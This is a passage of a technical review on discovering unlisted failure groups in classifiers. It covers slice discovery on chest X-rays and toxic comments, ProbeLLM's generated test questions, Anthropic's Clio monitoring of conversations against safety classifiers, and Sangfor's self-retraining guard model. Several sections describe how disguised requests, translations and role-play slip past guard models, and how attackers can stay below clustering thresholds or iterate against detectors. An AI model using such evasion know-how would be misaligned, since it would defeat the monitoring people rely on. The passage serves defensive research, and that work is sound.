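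They sort the validation examples by predicted branch and take the lowest accuracy in any branch. They use this pseudo-worst-group accuracy to choose the tree depth, the saved version of the model and the other settings, so no step needs group labels. The final model's true worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. Here the gains do remain without labeled validation groups, although the Waterbirds validation set is again balanced.

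The substitute score is useful only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as the true one. The rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 means the same order, was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits with very few 8s. An ordinary model already recognized many of the 8s, so the hard branch did not closely match the rare group. The method scored 93.7% there, against 93.9% for ordinary training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the split fails if the rare group is easy to learn. They have not tested the method on language.

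In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) infer environments by measuring how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, then splitting the training data at the median of this measure. After training with an invariance penalty, they keep several versions of the network. They fit a new last layer to each version using validation data with group labels, and choose the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

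ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Wang and colleagues report no run without group-labeled validation data, and their comparisons suggest that most of the Waterbirds gain depends on it. They tested four ways of building or using the environments, which gave worst-group accuracies of 69.0% to 81.2% before they refitted the last layer with the labeled groups and 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. After refitting, the version without an invariance penalty did as well as the standard one. Inferring better environments therefore made little difference once the last layer was refitted.

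Without such a correction, EIIL can improve little on ordinary training. With fixed settings and no group labels, Alavi measured 76.8% for EIIL and 74.1% for ordinary training on Waterbirds. On CelebA, EIIL scored 44.4% and ordinary training 44.8%.

### Substitutes for labeled validation groups

Worst-class accuracy is the easiest substitute to compute. Gourabathina and colleagues use it when group labels are unavailable, as does *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). The metric relies on failures in the unlisted group noticeably lowering the accuracy of a whole class. If an attack class makes up 1% of a guard model's harmful validation requests, missing every one of those attacks lowers accuracy on harmful requests by just one percentage point.

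Developers can also validate on data with a different mix of groups, such as requests from a later month or another country. Jo and colleagues did this on Waterbirds when they chose POTER's settings by average accuracy on the balanced validation set. A method called GIC compares two such datasets and looks for a feature that predicts the answer well in both but to different degrees. Both approaches assume that the unlisted group is more common in one dataset than in the other, and both still need correct answers for the new data. A feature whose relation to the answer changes may also be legitimate, so the impossibility result still applies unless the developer knows something about the shift.

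Disagreement between independently trained models can also point to the failures. XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the other's half. With Group DRO and no group labels, it scored 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments, according to figures that Wang and colleagues collected. Alavi replaced the known mistakes in MD-PEEL with low-confidence examples or examples on which two models disagreed. When exact edits were available, this confirmed the same edits in all nine runs.

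The version that doesn't need correct answers could be useful for live traffic, where nobody has judged most requests. But it assumes that the models give different answers, or are at least uncertain, on the unlisted group. If two guard models have learned the same shortcut, both may confidently pass the same disguised request. Using mistakes on labeled data avoids that problem, but some apparent mistakes will be annotators' errors.

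Intervention tests need neither group labels nor a second model. For example, a developer could remove the role-play framing from a harmful request and check whether the guard model's verdict changes. This assumes that the edit removes only the framing, that a validator can tell whether the request still asks for the same thing, and that the developer has thought of the right change to make. Alavi derives a statistical bound on the tested model's error, but it covers only the kinds of edit in the test, not other shortcuts.

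## Grouping errors in medical images and toxic comments

An intervention test is useful only once someone has an idea of what to change. Reading a model's mistakes can give someone that idea, but an error set usually mixes several kinds of mistake, as the one from Waterbirds did. Slice discovery sorts the mistakes before anyone reads them. It searches for error slices, which are failure groups made up of similar examples that the model often gets wrong.

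### From an error set to named groups

Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. A neural network turns each example into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar vectors.
2. An algorithm clusters the examples by their vectors and by the model's errors or predictions.
3. The developer measures the error rate in each cluster, preferably on examples that played no part in forming the clusters.
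4. A person looks at examples from the worst clusters and tries to say what they have in common.

The clusters depend heavily on the choice of vectors. If the vectors mostly reflect the subject of a request, two requests with the same disguise but different subjects will be far apart, and the disguise will never form a cluster. Some clusters also turn out to have no name.

Three early methods handled the second step differently. GEORGE, by Sohoni and colleagues (2020), clusters each class separately using the trained model's features, then gives the clusters to Group DRO as group labels. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues (2021), searches for a region of the model's features where the average loss is high, then repeats the search elsewhere. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022), takes its vectors from a separate network trained on images and text, which also lets it propose a description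 of each slice. It clusters examples by vector, correct answer and prediction, so the members of a slice tend to share a type of mistake. More recently, Anthropic's Clio has clustered AI conversations, and the security company Sangfor has clustered guard-model traffic.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Most tests of slice discovery use planted biases so that the correct groups are known in advance. In October 2026, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried slice discovery on real chest X-rays in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 223,228 images from CheXpert Plus, a dataset with unusually detailed records about its patients and images. They trained a network on 178,684 of the images to recognize cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. On 22,281 test images, the network was 87% accurate but detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

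They then ran a simplified version of Domino, which divides the images into 15 clusters so as to

maximize: Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is cluster j, zᵢ is the vector for image i and ŷᵢ is the network's prediction for that image. P(Sⱼ) is the cluster's share of the images, and the other two factors measure how typical the image's vector and prediction are of the cluster. The setting γ controls how much the predictions count. The vectors come from CLIP, a network trained on general images and their captions. The original Domino also includes the correct answer in this formula, but Bissoto and colleagues left it out so the method could assign a new patient to a cluster before anyone knows the diagnosis.

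The researchers fitted the clusters on 22,263 validation images and measured performance on the test images, so chance errors in the images used to find a cluster couldn't make it look bad. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters. In 11 of them, it differed significantly from accuracy on all the other test images, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Across 17 groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%.

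Part of that wider range comes from how the method forms clusters. The worst cluster consists almost entirely of images that the network classified as positive. About 61% of them show an enlarged heart, so the network's accuracy there is 61%. It detects 98% of the enlarged hearts in this cluster and correctly classifies only 2% of the other images as negative, but any group selected for positive predictions would have similar rates. Groups based on sex or age are not selected by the network's output, so they can't show such extremes.

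To name the clusters, the researchers compared how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside a cluster. They kept an attribute if the difference was statistically significant and measured at least 0.3 on a standard effect-size scale, about the difference between 50% and 35%. The clusters were more strongly associated with the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices than with demographics or other diseases.

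A name obtained this way may not explain the failure. In a cluster characterized by men with a high body mass index (BMI), the network detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual review. But in the same test set, the network detected 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as its overall rate. The combination of the two attributes may matter, or the patients in the cluster may share something else that nobody recorded. Similarly, if a developer names a cluster of missed attacks "long requests in formal English", that name may not explain why the attacks were missed. The developer can check by measuring the error rate on all requests that fit the name, including those outside the cluster.

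### The pacemaker cluster

The second-worst cluster, with 76% accuracy, is the study's best example of a discovery. The researchers looked through its images and kept seeing pacemakers, which CheXpert Plus does not label. A separate public list, which covers pacemakers in 200 of the test images, confirmed that they were a defining feature of the cluster.

They then used membership in this cluster as the group label for Group DRO. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker images. They did not use the pacemaker labels in training or tuning.

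The small gain is only weak evidence of a benefit. With at most 200 images, the standard error of a balanced accuracy near 70% is about three percentage points, roughly the size of the improvement. Bissoto and colleagues also do not report a comparison with Group DRO on a random group of the same size, which would show whether the choice of cluster mattered. They present the result as a proof of concept.

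The recorded attributes explain seven of the 15 clusters only partly or not at all, so the descriptions of those clusters include the word "unknown". The pacemaker cluster also did not include all the pacemaker images. Two clusters with similar profiles, both made up mainly of X-rays taken from the side, differed by six percentage points in accuracy. The researchers recommend that a specialist examine such clusters, and that hospitals treat a cluster with a high error rate as a warning even if nobody can explain it.

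When the researchers replaced CLIP's vectors with those from BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on biomedical images and text, some of the groups changed. The performance gaps were about as large, and a pacemaker cluster appeared again. But four clusters were associated with lung diseases, which CLIP had not separated, and the link with BMI disappeared. One run with one set of vectors can therefore miss groups that another would find.

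To test the method on known groups, the researchers also added two artifacts to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each more common in positive cases. The method separated all four combinations of the two. The test was fairly easy because the artifacts were designed to strongly affect the network's predictions.

A developer could use the simplified method on a guard model's live traffic, because assigning a request to a cluster doesn't require knowing whether the request is harmful. The developer would measure each cluster's error rate on a labeled sample, then send new requests from the clusters with the highest error rates to human reviewers. However, the method must assign every request to an existing cluster, so a new kind of attack could be assigned to a cluster with a low measured error rate and not be sent to reviewers.

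### Grouping a model's explanations

A network can fail on similar-looking images for different reasons, so some methods cluster heatmaps instead of the images themselves. A heatmap marks how much each region of an image contributed to the network's prediction. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) uses heatmaps to find "shortcut groups", sets of images in which a network appears to use a shortcut in the same place.

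Their method compares three networks. In the CelebA experiment, the audited network learned hair color from data in which hair color and gender were strongly correlated. A reference network learned hair color from roughly balanced data, and a third network learned to predict gender. For each image, the method ranks the regions in each network's heatmap and calculates

shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

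Here u holds the ranks for the audited network and v holds those for the gender network. The terms û and v̂ are the parts of u and v that a linear formula can predict from the reference network's ranks. A high value means the audited network relies on the same regions as the gender network, beyond what recognizing hair color would explain. A similar score, task alignment, compares the audited and reference networks after removing what the gender network explains.

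The method maps which image regions raise each score and reduces these maps to eight recurring patterns. An image can belong partly to several patterns. The network misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one CelebA pattern. Of these ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, so a person viewing them could easily guess that the network has trouble with blond men.

To test whether the groups help find errors, Achara and colleagues split each test set in half. They measured each group's error rate on one half, then used those rates to rank the images in the other half by risk. The table shows what share of all errors fell in the riskiest 20% of images, for two common network designs. The last two columns show what share of those images stayed in the riskiest 20% when the researchers retrained the networks. The level expected by chance is 20% for both measures.

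| Dataset and planted shortcut | Errors found, transformer | Errors found, ResNet | Overlap, transformer | Overlap, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: gender | 63.5% | 59.3% | 40% | 41% |
| CheXpert: sex | 57.1% | 40.2% | 53% | 39% |
| Waterbirds: background | 48.1% | 73.8% | 29% | 48% |
| Camelyon17 (tumor tissue): hospital | 43.4% | 46.2% | 32% | 31% |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions): image source | 40.2% | 31.5% | 38% | 26% |

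A reviewer who can check only a fifth of the images would therefore find 1.6 to 3.7 times as many errors as by picking at random. Achara and colleagues conclude that the ranking of individual images changes from one trained model to the next, while the group structure remains a stable guide to where errors are. The low overlap supports the claim about individual images. For the claim about groups, they kept the audited network fixed and retrained one of the two helper networks, and the patterns hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means identical). They did not directly compare the stability of groups with that of single-image rankings when the audited network itself changes.

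Ranking images by their individual task alignment, from lowest to highest, found more errors than grouping did in nine of the ten cases. On Camelyon17 with the transformer, ranking found 55.3% of the errors and grouping found 43.4%. Groups are still useful because a person can look at eight patterns and try to understand them, while a ranked list doesn't show what its top entries have in common.

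Shortcut groups also helped in an experiment to correct the audited network. Achara and colleagues weakened the network's internal signals in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthened them in regions linked to the task. On CheXpert with the transformer, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 12.8 percentage points using the maps of an image's shortcut groups, 6.5 points using the image's own maps, and 5.4 points using one map for the whole dataset.

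This method can't find an unlisted group on its own, because someone must name the attribute before the third network can learn to predict it. The researchers suggest using slice discovery first to propose attributes. For a guard model, the audit could show how a suspected shortcut operates, but not that it exists.

### Rare groups and automatic labels

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, clusters heatmaps without requiring a named attribute. A person looks at the clusters, decides which strategy each one represents and labels all its images at once. The method can work very well on simple data. In one example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one where the network relied on color and one where it relied on shape.

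The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy under harsher conditions. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each rare group. The researchers ran every correction method that needs group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy performed poorly with complex features, such as gender in CelebA, and with severe imbalance. Gender was difficult because a network can infer it from many facial details at once, so the heatmaps don't separate into clear groups.

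Eight examples may be too few for any method to cluster. This is a serious problem for safety data, where a new attack class may also start with only a few examples on different subjects.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which performed most consistently in the study, needs no group labels. It edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered a feature that shouldn't matter, so the edited image joins the training set with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, who judges individual images without having to name a group, although an unbiased model can take that role in experiments.

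### Confirming a slice with a few labels

Human judgment can also help define a slice once someone has noticed a few related errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. They suspected that the model treats colder places as more northern. GPT-5 also got a follow-up question wrong, answering that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes south. A person can confirm that both errors fit the same pattern.

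Active slice discovery turns this into a loop:

1. A person marks a few examples as inside or outside the slice.
2. A small classifier learns from these marks to predict which other examples belong.
3. The algorithm picks the example whose label would be most useful, often the one the classifier is least sure about.
4. The person marks it, the classifier trains again, and the loop continues until the labeling budget runs out.

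Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. They represented each comment either by the raw activity of a late layer in the language model Llama 3.1 8B or by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Slices based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad", were much harder, and some hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that mention the same identity tend to share words, while comments that readers disagree with can be about any topic.

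| Classifier and representation, "disagree" slice | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw activity | 85.8% | 250 |
| Neural network, sparse autoencoder | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Linear classifier, raw activity | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Linear classifier, sparse autoencoder | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result needed only 2% of the 12,504 available labels, but the neural network required careful tuning, which is hard with so few labels. The linear classifier needed little or no tuning, and the sparse autoencoder gave it higher accuracy with fewer than a third as many labels. Choosing the comments the classifier was least sure about worked better than choosing them at random or for variety.

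These figures are probably optimistic, since each is the highest test accuracy that a classifier reached at any point in the loop. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most comments lie outside the slice.

More importantly, the experiment used slices already in the dataset and took labels from it instead of from a person. It therefore measured how quickly the loop could learn a known category, not whether people would agree on the boundaries of a new one or how anyone would find the first few examples.

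For safety data, the loop is useful after someone has discovered a type of attack. A reviewer who has noticed three harmful requests disguised in the same way could use it to find more like them in a large collection, and so build training and test sets for that type of attack. The reviewer will probably need many more labels if the disguise depends on tone or strategy than if it has telltale words.

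### Generating new failures

All of these methods search a fixed pool of examples, so they can't find failures that don't appear in it. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new test questions, using the results of earlier ones to guide the next.

The ProbeLLM system starts with questions from existing benchmarks that the tested model got wrong. Another language model then writes new questions in one of two ways. In a "macro" step, it is given a representative sample of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. In a "micro" step, it changes details of an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, to test whether the error recurs.

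The questions form a tree, with each new question attached to the one that prompted it. To decide where to continue, ProbeLLM gives each branch v a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β · √(log N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of questions the system has generated from branch v, E(v) is the number of those the tested model got wrong, and N(u) is the number generated from the parent branch u. The first term favors branches that have produced many errors, the second favors branches the system has rarely tried, and β sets the balance between them.

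Suppose the parent has produced 100 questions and β is 0.5. A branch with 30 errors in 50 questions scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, while a branch with 2 errors in 4 questions scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04. The system tries the second branch next because four questions are too few to estimate its true error rate reliably.

An automatic search for failures also needs a reliable way to recognize them. ProbeLLM asks only questions with a definite answer, and the model that writes them can search the web or run code to find that answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's response with the reference answer. Five human annotators found 93.6% of the reference answers they checked to be correct, and they agreed with every GPT-5.2 verdict they reviewed.

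Some references are still wrong, which makes correct responses count as failures. If only 6.4% of the references are wrong but a tested model fails 40% of the questions, up to 16% of its apparent failures could be false. As with mislabeled training data, these cases could form a false group if the same kind of question often misleads the question writer.

To group the failures, ProbeLLM adds a short description of the error to each question before turning the text into a vector, because the clusters would otherwise mostly reflect topics. A language model writes a summary of each cluster from its most typical failures and a few borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help it describe where the problem stops. One summary described how a model made a small slip in one step of a long binary calculation, carried the error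 through to the end and then contradicted itself when checking the result.

Annotators usually found the clusters coherent. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time. However, in one comparison, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit into any cluster, depending on the tested model.

ProbeLLM produced more clusters than the failures from five existing benchmarks did:

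| Tested model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

The difference isn't due to ProbeLLM collecting more failures. For Llama, multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 240 clustered failures from each source. For Claude, it gives fewer from ProbeLLM than from the benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them, only a small fraction of the clusters contained failures from both, and many contained only failures from ProbeLLM.

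Not all of those clusters should count as new kinds of weakness, since some may show a familiar error in a new subject. The search tends to produce small, tight clusters that differ from the benchmarks, because macro steps are designed to move to new topics and micro steps create close variants of the same question. Still, the model gets these new questions wrong, and searching the benchmarks alone could not have revealed those errors.

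This approach relies on tests with definite answers, but whether a model should refuse a request is often a matter of judgment, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended tests to future work. To adapt the approach to attacks, a developer could start from requests that people have already judged harmful and let the system search for ways to disguise them. The right verdict would then be known in advance, as long as each disguise preserves what the request asks for. The search could find classes of attack that have no examples in the safety data, but only those that the model writing the requests can produce.

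## Anthropic's Clio: finding what a safety classifier misses

Requests from real users, unlike disguised versions of known harmful requests, aren't labeled as harmful or harmless, so a guard model's logs don't show which of its decisions were wrong. People could label the requests by hand, but users of a large AI service send millions of messages a day, many of them private.

In December 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a partial way around this problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts conversations into clusters. The researchers used it to compare Anthropic's existing classifiers for harmful use with a Claude model that rated how worrying each conversation looked. If the two disagree about a whole cluster, one of them is probably making the same mistake repeatedly, and staff can investigate that cluster instead of reading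 every conversation.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", works in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it in one or two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. The usual question is what the user wants overall.
2. Another network turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers.
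3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into k clusters, often thousands. It assigns each vector to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names and describes each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, which helps it pick out what is distinctive.
5. The same model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.

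Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

The question asked in the first step determines what the clusters can reveal. If the question is what the user wants, the summaries group requests by subject rather than by how they are disguised. Tamkin and colleagues mention that the question could instead be about the user's prompting style, which would probably work better for finding classes of attack.

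Clio's grouping seems fairly reliable. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time for ordinary subjects and 84% for harmful ones. When reviewers rejected the name of a cluster of flagged conversations, it was usually because the name described the harm too generically. An analyst could easily overlook a new attack class under such a name.

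In ordinary research, Clio discards clusters with few users to protect those users' privacy. Safety runs keep these clusters, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### Comparing two judges

For the comparison, Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024. A Claude model gave each one a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). They then calculated each cluster's average score and the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

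| | Classifiers flag many | Classifiers flag few |
|---|---|---|
| High average concern | Both judges see harm | Possible missed harm |
| Low average concern | Possible false alarm | Both judges see no harm |

Across clusters, the correlation between the two measures was 0.71, so a linear fit on one measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The judges could still disagree about many clusters.

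The false alarms included requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that résumés triggered the classifiers because they are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target someone. If so, personal details were a spurious feature.

The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The other 69% of the role-play conversations weren't necessarily all misses, since a cluster with a high average score can still contain harmless conversations. A miss also didn't necessarily lead to a harmful reply, because Claude may have refused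 the request.

The translations are a good example of an unlisted group. Anthropic's rules already prohibited sexually explicit content, but the classifiers handled translations of it badly. The classifiers may have learned to treat translation as harmless, much as the Waterbirds network treats a forest as a sign of a landbird.

Clustering also exposed abuse that reviewing conversations one at a time could not have caught. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play.

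### Computer use and the 2024 elections

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected problems but didn't know what kind. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff had tested it for risks before release, but they also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped the company refine its safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't describe a new kind of misuse.

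*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives more detail about the same launch. Their system, which Anthropic described in February 2025, briefly summarizes each interaction, then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report for human reviewers. Looking across interactions matters because a single click on a website could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and reviewers can distinguish the two only by the pattern of activity.

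The system works from a written list of harms, but its instructions also include flagging anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This unlisted harm was easy to find because language models are trained on text that describes explosives as dangerous. That text supplies the kind of outside information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary for telling a misleading feature from a reliable one. It would be less help with a harm that nobody had written about.

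Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to politics or voting, and Clio then clustered them. Most of the uses that Tamkin and colleagues describe were benign, such as explaining the political system. Some clusters led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and account removals. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

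### What the comparison can miss

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't identify rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't establish what a user intends, especially if someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to several models. A run that finds no misuse doesn't rule it out, because an attacker might deliberately stay below the level at which activity forms its own cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret for this reason.

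Averaging makes small groups even harder to see. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 chemistry questions contains 20 disguised requests for help with a weapon. Even if the scoring model gives each of the 20 a score of 5 and everything else a 1, the average is only 1.08. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with averages below 1.75 out of their published chart for readability. To reach 1.75, the disguised requests would have to make up almost a fifth of the cluster.

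A more basic problem is that they treated the concern score as the truth when judging the classifiers. If the scoring model and the classifiers both miss a harm, its cluster looks the same as a harmless one. This could happen often, because the scoring model and the classifiers are related and may share the same shortcuts. The scoring model was a version of Claude (the main text of the Clio paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an appendix names Claude 3 Haiku). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training.

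In a test of the concern score, human raters and Claude scored the same 200 conversations, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of the conversations, and the other half were random. The sample is a reasonable check on false alarms, but it probably contained very few harms that the tools had missed, so the test doesn't settle how well the score works on those harms, where it matters most.

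Clio excluded traffic from trusted organizations whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping their data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a remedy in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, and misuse detection uses the data stored there. One reason for the change was that criminals had stolen customers' credentials, and such theft is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. The rollout was due to begin in the fall.

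### Related systems

*LeakSealer* (2025) adapts the idea of clustering conversations. It groups past requests together with the model's responses, then selects a representative of each group as well as the outliers. A language model examines the representatives, and the service provider gets a report of uses the system wasn't designed for, which may be attacks or just new ways of using it. Keeping the outliers could help find rare events, which k-means forces into the nearest cluster, but someone still has to review them.

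*Urania* (2025) follows Clio's approach but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues had considered this difficult to apply to detailed text descriptions. The limit protects users, but a pattern found in only a few conversations can barely affect the output, so the design is poorly suited to finding a new attack early.

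*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses evidence from outside the conversation logs. Its pipeline sorts social media posts, support tickets and app reviews about AI harms into a taxonomy and identifies categories missing from a company's internal list of risks. Because the evidence comes from people's complaints, the pipeline could reveal harms that both of Clio's judges missed, but it is less likely to reveal an attack that its users keep to themselves.

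Clio is still in use, now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions use it for their own studies. Before that year's congressional elections, the company analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. In a sample of 250,000, that would be five conversations. Known violations therefore seem rare, but the figure doesn't measure how common unforeseen ones are.

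### From monitoring to better classifiers

Finding a missed harm protects future users only if the developer then changes something. Sumers and colleagues use their findings to decide where Anthropic needs new classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes several investigations that combined Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers. In the most novel case, a commercial operation had Claude run more than 100 fake social media accounts and decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic banned the accounts responsible and applied lessons from each case to its other controls. Later that year, Anthropic explained that problems flagged by its monitoring can also lead to changes in Claude's instructions or in the reward models that score its answers during training. Neither 2025 source reports how much the changes improved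 detection.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. Every action fitted an existing entry. But the most dangerous users differed from the rest by building software that let an AI agent carry out a chain of steps on its own, and the catalog had no entry for that. One espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used, but received the highest possible risk score.

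A list can therefore cover every step of an attack and still leave out the feature that makes the attack dangerous. Anthropic responded by extending its classifiers and probes (additional detectors) to cover techniques common among the highest-risk users. It also began developing signals for autonomous operations that the catalog doesn't describe. But the study included only accounts Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show what the company's detection still missed.

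Attackers also adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used the lessons to strengthen its safeguards. In one operation, a suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. An attacker could run a similar loop against a guard model, so a developer who retrains one on a newly found attack class should also test it on requests that arrive after the update.

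## Sangfor's guardrail: finding new threats in traffic and retraining on errors

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guard model that screens conversations with its customers' AI systems. Since April 2026 it has updated this model mainly through an automated system that writes training examples for newly found threats and retrains the model on them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this system, called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* and test the guard model before and after six rounds of retraining.

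The guard model is small (1.7 billion parameters) and labels each conversation harmful or harmless. Its first version went into production on March 30, 2026, after training on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Before SESG, Sangfor's in-house defenders (the "blue team") found each new threat, annotators labeled fresh examples by hand, and engineers retrained the model. Each threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the company could handle three or four a month.

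### Two ways of finding threats

A guard model can miss a harmful request because the request disguises a familiar harm in a new way, or because the model's training data never covered that kind of harm.

Sangfor's blue team manually collects new disguises from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable because disguises vary so much.

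New kinds of harm also come to light mainly through customers. A bank might notice, for example, that the guard model lets through requests for help with gambling. But SESG also searches live traffic for harms that nobody has named:

1. A text network called BGE-M3 turns each conversation into a vector, and the system finds the 10 training examples with the most similar vectors.
2. It calculates a novelty score, the average distance to those 10 examples.
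3. It keeps the conversations whose score exceeds a threshold and groups them into clusters.
4. The blue team reviews each cluster that reaches 30 members and decides whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

The novelty score of a conversation x is

s(x) = (1/10) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))], summed over the 10 nearest training examples x′

φ(x) is the vector for x, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A near copy of 10 training examples therefore scores close to 0, and a conversation whose similarity to its nearest examples averages 0.6 scores 0.4.

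The system scores each training example against all the others and uses the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1,000 in 100,000 conversations would exceed it, so the clustering step has to remove a lot of noise. Each retraining adds the new examples to the training data and resets the threshold, so a harm the model has learned no longer looks new.

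The score doesn't require correct answers, so it works on unlabeled traffic. It could find a harm that both of Clio's judges overlook. But it measures how unusual a conversation is, not whether the guard model misjudged it. If customers started using an AI system for a new product, their conversations would form a cluster too, while harmful conversations on a familiar subject might never score above the threshold. A new attack with only 20 examples would go unreviewed because its cluster would be too small.

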